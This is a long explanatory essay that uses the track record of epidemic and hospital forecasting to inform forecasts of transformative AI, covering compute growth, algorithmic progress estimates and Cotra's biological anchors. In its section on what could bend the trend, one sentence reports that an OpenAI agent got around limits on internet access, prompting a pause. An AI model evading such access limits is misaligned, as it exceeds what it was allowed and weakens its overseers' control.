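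The teams gave ranges as well as single numbers, and the scoring had to reward ranges that were narrow and contained the outcome. The score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome missed it, and lower scores are better. Suppose a team predicts 800 to 1,200 patients and there are 1,210. It scores 800, with 400 for the width and 400 for missing by ten. A team that predicted 600 to 1,400 also scores 800, all for the width. The Hub's main measure, the weighted interval score, combines several such intervals with the error of the central estimate.

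Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared each with a baseline that repeated the latest week's number, with a range based on past weekly changes. Nine of the other 27 models did no better than the baseline. The most accurate model, an ensemble of all the eligible forecasts, had 39% less error than the baseline. It was rarely the best for any single prediction, but it was in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. IHME's later model had 21% less error than the baseline, but its 95% intervals contained the outcome only 59% of the time.

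Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times that of their one-week forecasts. Most of the added error at longer range came from underprediction, because the models did not allow enough for the chance that deaths would rise again.

The Hub's case forecasts were worse, and they were least accurate when people most needed them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million of them. At the state level, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the true number. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the number of cases fell outside the interval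 for most places at every forecast horizon, including one week.

Most teams did worse than the baseline while cases were rising or falling quickly, even though the baseline always predicts no change. The baseline did better because its prediction ranges were wider. The teams often recognized that cases might rise but were too confident about how fast.

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because reported cases rise before deaths do, and most of the death models used case counts. Ordinary health data contain no similar early signal for cases. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found the same difference. Several models beat a simple baseline on deaths up to four weeks ahead, but on cases only over shorter periods. However, death forecasts are less useful for prevention, since many of the people who will die are already ill.

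Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only by how well they predict sharp turns, because this may favour a model that predicts dramatic changes all the time. Such an evaluation would leave out the weeks in which that model's false alarms occurred.

### Forecasts of hospital admissions

Health agencies now routinely forecast hospital admissions directly, which is closer to what a hospital manager needs. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied three seasons of the CDC's forecasts of flu admissions, which reach up to three weeks ahead. At the national level, the CDC's ensemble had 30%, 26% and 44% less error than a baseline in successive seasons. Its 95% intervals contained the actual value 81% of the time in 2022–23 and slightly over 90% of the time in the next two seasons.

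The researchers also tested whether giving more weight to recently accurate models would help. Sometimes it did, but no version worked best every time. A version based on the previous six weeks improved the national forecasts for two seasons and made them worse in the third, when admissions changed quickly and peaked more than once. In 2022–23, a weighted average based on the previous four weeks had three and a half times the error of the ordinary ensemble. A model may have been accurate recently only because it suits the current phase of an epidemic.

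*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) assesses two-week forecasts that the UK Health Security Agency gave to health managers and officials. The forecasts' 90% intervals contained the outcome about 90% of the time. The direction of change was harder to predict. The agency classed a change of at least 20% in two weeks as an increase or a decrease and anything smaller as stable, so a random guess among the three categories would be right a third of the time.

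| Share of forecasts with the right direction | Local health area | Region | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 51% | 59% | 63% |
| COVID-19 | 35% | 33% | 56% |

For both diseases, forecasts of direction were less reliable for the local managers who have to find the beds than for national officials. COVID-19 admissions changed little that winter, so they were easy to predict, but the forecasters still sometimes gave "stable" too low a probability. Flu admissions were hardest to predict around their peak in late December. The agency published nothing then because the forecasters and their users had agreed to pause over Christmas, so managers had to rely on older forecasts in the busiest weeks.

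Hospital forecasts are therefore useful a week or two ahead and much less useful a month ahead. In the example above, a hospital with 400 patients has nine days left, which is well within the useful range. But its managers needed to act by the time it had 371 patients. The number of patients was then growing rapidly, and forecasters have tended to predict too few patients during rapid growth.

### Looking for signs that R is approaching 1

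Forecasting an outbreak before it starts would give managers more time than forecasting it after patients begin to arrive. In theory, case numbers should show critical slowing down as *R* rises towards 1. Each imported case leads to a chain of infections that takes longer to die out, so case numbers should fluctuate more and return to normal more slowly.

The second European wave of COVID-19 was a good test of early warning indicators, because *R* had fallen below 1 in the spring of 2020 and rose above it again later that year. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) calculated ten indicators for 27 countries in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*. No more than three indicators rose significantly in any country. In most countries, more indicators fell than rose, and the variance was among those that fell.

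They traced the problem to the first wave. Cases were still falling from that wave when *R* began to rise, and the fluctuations shrank as cases fell. In simulations, variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave if *R* had first stayed at 0.5 for 200 days. When it stayed there for only 50 days, both indicators fell at first. The theory requires a system to settle before it drifts slowly towards the threshold, and case numbers in Europe had not settled.

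Proverbio and colleagues chose ten countries and regions with good data. The theory ought to work in six of them, where *R* had mostly risen slowly and the random fluctuations were fairly well behaved. The other four did not meet both conditions. They scored each indicator on how well it distinguished the period around the start of the second wave from earlier weeks, with 0.5 meaning no better than guessing and 1 meaning perfect. In the first group, variance scored 0.67 or 0.71, depending on how they removed the underlying trend. In the second group, it scored 0.20 or less because it tended to fall when it should have risen according to the theory.

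The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week in a population of about 600,000. Most places never had such good data. Five days is also shorter than the ten days between infection and admission in the hospital example, although the warning would come while case numbers were still low.

Rising variance can also be a false alarm. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) explain in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* that variance and recovery time can increase even when a system is not approaching a tipping point. They suggest using this effect to anticipate waves of infection, which may be useful, but it means that a rise in variance alone is not evidence that *R* is nearing 1. Health agencies would usually do better to estimate *R* directly from recent cases.

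### Forecasts that defeat themselves

An epidemic forecast can change the epidemic by leading people to wear masks, which can affect the outbreak. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* contrasts this with carrying an umbrella, which does not affect a storm.

Earlier in the outbreak, the same hospital has 200 patients, and the number is doubling every seven days. A forecaster announces that the hospital will be full in 16 days. People stay at home, infections drop sharply, and the number of patients peaks at about 540 ten days after the announcement. The forecast is wrong by almost half, but it may have kept the hospital from filling up. A forecast that the worst is over can fail in the opposite way, if it leads people to relax.

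The Forecast Hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in behaviour and policy, but Cramer and colleagues found that most models relied on assumptions about what people would do. Only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. This is understandable, because predicting behaviour requires predicting political decisions. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) found in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* that such changes made forecasts less accurate.

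Forecasters could easily excuse any failed warning by claiming that people listened. To test that claim, we can check whether behaviour changed early enough to explain the result and whether the forecast erred in the expected direction. If people respond to warnings with caution, forecasts should turn out too high. During the rising phases of the American waves, when the warnings mattered most, forecasts were usually too low, so people's caution cannot explain those failures.

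A forecaster can avoid some of the confusion by publishing two numbers, one for what will happen if behaviour stays the same and one for what they expect to happen. Anyone can later check the second number against what happened. The first is much harder to check, because that requires a model of what would have happened if behaviour had not changed.

### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI, and so does the need to act before the output looks alarming. Developers train a model for months before the public can use it, so by the time outsiders notice a new ability, its successor may already be in training. The track record of hospital forecasts also gives AI forecasters good reasons to combine several forecasting models, use wider ranges than feel natural and check that they can beat a very simple rule. A forecast about AI can also make itself wrong, for example if its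 warning leads companies to pause training.

The largest difference is that hospital managers know how many beds they have. An AI forecaster is more like a manager who does not know whether the hospital has 1,000 beds or 100,000. If there are 400 patients and the number doubles every seven days, 1,000 beds would fill in 9 days and 100,000 in 56. The link from input to output is also weaker, since nobody knows how much economic change follows from a given amount of training compute.

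AI forecasters may be able to look further ahead than outbreak forecasters. An outbreak that doubles every week doubles about four times in a month, while frontier training compute, which doubles every 5.2 months, takes about 21 months to double four times. Whether compute forecasts stay accurate for that long depends on how steadily compute grows. COVID-19 was hard to predict partly because millions of people could change their behaviour within days. Companies cannot build data centres or chip factories that quickly, though they can cancel them.

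Weekly scoring is the advantage of outbreak forecasting that is hardest to reproduce for transformative AI, which would arrive only once. The Forecast Hub could grade a model on up to 17,006 combinations of place, week and forecast horizon, and its researchers could see that 95% intervals were often far too narrow. AI forecasters can still build a record on the parts of their calculation that can be checked sooner, such as the size of the largest training run a year from now, and compare their results with a baseline that assumes the recent growth rate will continue.

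## Choosing the input to track and projecting it

AI forecasters have to choose which input to track, whereas forecasters of hospital demand rarely argue about this because infected people are the ones who fill the beds. AI forecasters can track model size, company spending on training, the price of computing, training compute, or *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year. Effective compute leaves out the least but is the hardest to measure.

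### Why model size lost its value

In 2020 the number of parameters was the obvious thing to follow. Developers published it, and it was rising fast. It was also closely tied to training compute, which for a simple language model is roughly

**training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text**

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Model size and training compute would have kept rising together if every developer had trained on a similar amount of text.

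Early scaling researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use only ten times as many parameters. Many developers then made models smaller still, because small models are cheaper to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and took about as much compute to train. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. Most frontier models since GPT-4 have been smaller than GPT-4, as tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, so a forecaster who tracked size would have concluded that progress had stopped.

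### What money and chips leave out

Spending is easier to find out, since companies announce it and journalists report it. Executives also set it directly. But a dollar buys more computing each year, so a forecast based on spending alone predicts the event too late.

The price of computing has the opposite gap, because it does not measure how much computing anyone buys. It also changes unevenly. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became most of new spending. Anyone who measured the trend during the flat period would have thought that cheaper hardware was no longer contributing.

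Training compute reflects spending and the price of compute, but not improvements in algorithms or data. If this year's methods need a tenth of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP achieves what would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP with last year's methods, so its effective compute is 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Multiplying the factors

The growth of effective compute breaks down into four factors:

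**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in training length × algorithmic progress**

The spending and length figures below come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the price figure is from November 2026.

| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training cluster | 3× | 0.48 |
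| FLOP per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Length of the training run | 1.13× | 0.05 |
| Training compute (the first three multiplied) | 5× | 0.70 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3× to 10× | 0.48 to 1.0 |
| Effective compute | 15× to 50× | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The first three factors multiply to 5.05, which agrees with the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly. Spending accounts for about two thirds of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

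"Spending" here means the purchase price of the chips and the equipment around them. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If that cost covers the chips only for the duration of the run, it already rises with the run's length, and multiplying by length as well would count it twice. The forecaster should then multiply only 3.5 by 1.49, which gives 5.2.

The length of training runs cannot grow for long. The largest runs last about 100 days, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer who wants the best performance per dollar would not train for more than about nine months. If length grows 13% a year, runs would reach that limit in eight years.

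### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers do not observe algorithmic progress directly. They estimate it as the improvement that compute does not explain, so any error in the rest of the calculation ends up in the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate productivity from the growth that capital and labour do not explain.

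The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. The compute needed to match the image-recognition program AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. But the rate depends heavily on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. These rates amount to threefold and roughly 250,000-fold progress a year, and the second is not believable. Comparing just two models can give an even less plausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which compounds to a 244-million-fold gain over twelve months.

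*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses more of the data by fitting a scaling law in which each parameter and token becomes more productive by a fixed percentage each year. The fit gives about threefold progress a year between 2012 and 2023, the figure most people quote. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

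Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. They modelled the score as

***C* = *k* ln *F* + *b***

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in several sizes with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with fixed compute would therefore gain 0.297 points, and a developer content with a fixed score could divide its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

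Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimate of progress. The LLaMA 2 family has a *k* of 0.20, which gives fourfold progress, while the Llama 3.1 family has a *k* of 0.12, which gives twentyfold. The lower *k* gives a higher estimate because if compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Across the families and their margins of error, the estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

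Estimates of progress in methods also depend on the period chosen. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier score rose by 0.352 points a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 points a year afterwards. Fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points a year. If better methods account for the rest, they improved 1.6-fold a year before the break and 12-fold a year after it. This calculation is rough, and Ho and colleagues' method for detecting such breaks found one in 38% of tests on artificial data with no acceleration. Still, the calculation helps explain why estimates from recent models are so much higher than those from the previous decade.

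*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest widely discussed figures. It returns to the simple method for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement gives about 60-fold.

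| Source | What it covers | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Score on many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× (overall guess 20×) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | Informal judgement on all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

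*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other sources that imply progress of three- to fourfold a year, near the bottom of this range. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studies the price of running models on benchmarks rather than the compute needed to train them.

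### Catching up and going first

The MIRI figure measures *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. Followers can use methods the leader couldn't, such as distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they attribute the teacher's contribution to algorithmic progress.

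Distillation does not help anyone reach a level of capability that no model has reached yet. A forecaster who wants to know when transformative AI will first appear should therefore give catch-up estimates little weight. They are more relevant to how soon other companies could follow.

### When better methods go with bigger runs

Any estimate based on past models can be biased because companies do not choose their compute at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the threefold estimate treats all companies in a given year as having equally good methods. But some companies have better methods than others, and they know this from small experiments before they decide how large a training run to pay for.

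If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the statistical fit attributes the strong results of large runs to scale, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The bias reverses if companies with better methods train on less data, perhaps because they can stay ahead without the expense. Whitfill thinks either is possible. In his simulation, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between quality of methods and amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he let companies differ.

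The fit to past models seems to underestimate the effect of scale. It puts the exponent for the effect of more data at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put it at about 0.37. Whitfill writes that, on a first pass, algorithmic progress could be overstated by a factor of nine.

That factor of nine applies to the continuous growth rate, so it turns threefold progress a year into 3^(1/9), or 1.13-fold. At that rate, algorithmic progress would be barely worth including. But Epoch AI calculates that gpt-oss-20b's advantage over GPT-3 at equal compute implies two- to fivefold progress a year, which is hard to reconcile with such a low rate. Whitfill also acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for other reasons. His note is a better reason to widen the range than to lower the central estimate.

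### Gains that depend on scale

The decomposition multiplies algorithmic progress by compute as though the two were independent, but they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and most contributed less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so combining the innovations gave only a 7.9-fold improvement over an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate measurements.

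They found that most of the missing gains came from the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending these curves to 2023 compute levels gave a 3,360-fold total gain from all the innovations. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and the 2022 advice about balancing parameters with training text.

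Suppose nobody invents anything for five years but companies keep training larger Transformers. Efficiency would seem to grow every year if measured against an LSTM, but not at all if measured against the first Transformer. Some of what researchers record as steady invention may therefore be compute growth counted twice, and if compute growth slowed, measured algorithmic progress would slow too.

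*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this conclusive evidence against multiplying the two factors, which is too strong. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10²³. They also did not test improvements in data, which may account for most of the efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Companies now spend billions of dollars on filtering, buying and generating training data, and some of the gains from better data might continue even if compute growth slowed.

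Algorithmic progress of three- to tenfold a year seems a reasonable central range for forecasting when a new ability first arrives, with a real chance that the true rate is outside it. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast assumed slower progress. Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress, 2× to 50×, spans 1.4 orders of magnitude, while the interval for growth in training compute, 4× to 6×, spans less than 0.2. Almost all the uncertainty about effective compute therefore comes from algorithmic progress, and measuring training compute more precisely would hardly reduce it.

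### Why the input is harder to read in 2026

The last solid figure for a record training run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, is more than a year old. Fivefold growth per year since then implies a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but no published estimate confirms one. *Over eight months of progress in two* found no reliable figures for recent models and speculates, from Anthropic's total supply of computing power, that Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP.

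Forecasters can at least calculate what was possible:

**largest possible run = chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training**

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, a 100-day run on the whole data centre would come to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Continuing the trend is therefore still physically possible, though it would take most of this data centre.

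Companies have also stopped using more compute for every new model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Each earlier generation of GPT had been about a hundred times the size of the one before, and *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Scaling still worked, since GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and improved by roughly the expected amount, but OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute.

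That way was post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning can grow very fast while it uses a small share of training compute. If it uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can expand it a hundredfold by doubling the total. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that AI companies said early that year that they could keep up the pace for only one or two more years. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was still unusually fast in October 2026 suggests that any such slowdown was small by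 then, or that something else had offset it.

A growing share of compute is also used after training, since models that reason at length or work through long tasks need a lot of it for each answer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Figures for training compute leave out this use, and they also leave out experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A forecaster in 2026 should therefore track the total computing power that the leading companies control as well as their largest training runs. The total is a cruder measure, but data centres are harder to keep secret than training runs.

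### What could bend the trend

Tripling the cost of the largest cluster every year requires sums that few companies have ever raised. In Epoch AI's median scenario, a single cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, compared with $30 billion in the cautious scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. So far revenue has kept pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and then more than tripled in three months.

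If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year for another four years, it would pass $3 trillion, about a tenth of the American economy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 article predicting that OpenAI and Anthropic will take a growing share of the world's AI compute, after which further scaling "would require an economic transformation". The forecast is therefore partly circular, because the input can keep its growth rate only if the output, AI's effect on the economy, has already begun to arrive.

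If spending growth fell to 20% a year, as the median scenario assumes after 2030, and training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.2 × 1.49). Each tenfold increase would then take four years instead of 1.4.

Electricity may become a limit at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the training runs in its first draft of the scenarios would together need an implausible amount of power in 2030, so it cut the median cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion. The revised median scenario still needs about 50 gigawatts for training, half of what forecasters expect all the world's AI data centres to use, and the aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so shortages in the next two years should already be partly visible in what companies have started building.

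Some of the parts in AI chips are also scarce. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two thirds of the chips' component cost, so a memory shortage would raise the price of computing even if processors kept improving. User demand was also growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, which gave companies a reason to move chips from training to serving users.

A company can also pause training on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after one of its agents got around limits on internet access, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

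A short pause in training barely affects a long forecast. At fivefold growth a year, losing two weeks leaves the input 6% lower than it would have been and delays the crossing date by at most two weeks. A longer pause is harder to model because data-centre construction may continue. A company that stops training for a year while its data centres grow could resume with a much larger run and return to the old trend in one step. A pause that also stopped construction would cause a lasting delay. The effect also depends on whether competitors keep training, since one of them could set the next record. Forecasters should treat a pause as a gap in the data. If they include the flat months in a fitted line, it will show slower growth, as though chips had become harder to buy.

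### How much a slowdown would delay abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon for software tasks. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments:

**d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ**

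*A* is the quality of algorithms, *E* is experimental compute, λ is the return to more experiments, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β, so it stays constant only if *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. When growth in compute slows, algorithmic progress therefore slows in proportion. If the horizon follows a power law in effective compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

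If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's projections of its own spending imply, the projected date at which models complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI does the research. It assumes that only experiments limit progress, not researchers, so it cannot produce an acceleration driven by software alone. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the AI-assisted acceleration METR found at Anthropic is evidence against the assumption that only experiments limit progress. The power law is based on two families of models, and the curve flattens somewhat at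 the top. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. It is most useful as a warning that a forecaster who slows compute but leaves algorithmic progress at its old rate will probably underestimate the delay.

### Making the projection

Compute grows by multiplication, so the fit should use its logarithm:

**log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *bt***

The slope *b* is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year, and 10^*b* is the annual growth factor. If the forecaster fitted a curve to the raw numbers rather than their logarithms, the last one or two runs would determine almost all of its shape. The forecaster also has to decide which models to include, since small models vastly outnumber large ones. Epoch AI uses models that were among the five largest when they came out.

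The next step is to repeat the fit from different starting dates. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. A line fitted through the whole period would match neither rate. When the slope changes with the starting date, the spread of slopes is a better guide to the uncertainty than the margin of error of any one slope. It also helps to hold back the most recent data and try to predict them. Ho and colleagues did this for their capability score with a cutoff of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and the line slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

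The next step is to check whether the projected training runs are physically feasible. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. The table extends the trend from Grok 4 to that month and shows how long each run would take at Hyperion, again at 40% of full speed.

| Growth per year | Largest run by January 2028 | Days needed at Hyperion |
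|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 39 |
| 4× | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 126 |
| 5× | 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 221 |
| 6× | 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 348 |

The last row exceeds the nine-month limit. The 5× row fits, but the run would have to start long before Hyperion reached full size. Developers could get around this by linking several sites or by using less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. A reasonable forecast is 5 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with the lower half more likely than the trend alone suggests.

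Forecasters looking beyond 2028 should put most of their effort into projecting spending. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the cost of the largest cluster varies by a factor of 33, while uncertainty about hardware and training length together contributes a factor of three to ten. Forecasters should also avoid drawing the factors independently, because a boom that raises spending also pays for more experiments, and a shortage of capital slows both. Otherwise, a bad year for one factor will too often cancel a good year for another, and the final range will be too narrow.

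## Estimating how much input the event requires

A forecaster who has projected training compute to 2030 still needs to know how much of it transformative AI would take. That threshold is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has crossed it and no accepted theory predicts it. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate it by comparison with the human brain, the difficulty of telling a model's writing from a person's, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish.

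### Starting from the brain

The best-known estimate is by Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI means transformative AI. She asked how much compute it would take to train one transformative model with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of research. Fixing the algorithms keeps the threshold in constant units, and a forecaster can lower it later to allow for better methods. Her main formula is

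**training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α**

*F* is the computation the model does in each second of experience, *P* is its number of parameters, *KP*^α is the number of examples it needs to learn from, and *H* is the length of one example in seconds.

Cotra based *F* on the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives an argument for the middle of that range. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each carries a signal about once a second, and each signal is worth about one FLOP. Cotra took 10¹⁵ and multiplied it by ten, because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, often using 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

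Her model therefore does 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. For written text, that is three or four words, according to Epoch AI's summary of her work.

To convert computation into parameters, Cotra looked at existing networks, which did roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. A model would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to match human speech and reactions. These figures imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

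Larger models need more examples. Cotra estimated the number as 1,700 × *P*^0.8, which comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ for a model of this size. She called the remaining variable, *H*, her biggest source of uncertainty.

### How long one example has to be

A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might not get it for years. Cotra calls *H* the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. She considered three ranges, with middle values of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

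Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly AI models learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills on the job about as fast as people do. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to design a way of learning that efficiently by hand, so they would have to train a model to do it. Natural selection produced that ability in animals over generations that lasted months or years, and each training example might need to last about as long.

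There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human raters can reward a model for good intermediate work before the final outcome is known, much as a teacher can reward a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. And some long tasks depend mostly on skills used over short periods. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

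Most training would probably mix short and long examples, and their average length depends heavily on the mix. If only 1% of the examples last a year and the rest are very short, the average is still about 3.7 days. Cotra also tried a mix of ten lengths, each ten times the last, from one second to about 32 years. A fixed share of the examples has the shortest length, the same share of the remainder has the next length, and so on. With a share of 80%, the average is 15 minutes, and with 20%, it is 4.4 years. The second case requires about 150,000 times as much compute as the first, and nobody knew which share was closer to the truth.

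Multiplying Cotra's central values gives 2 × 10³² FLOP for a 32-second horizon. She combined full probability distributions instead, and her medians are lower: 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁸ for long ones.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

Cotra called these estimates the neural network anchors, and she added three others that use biology differently.

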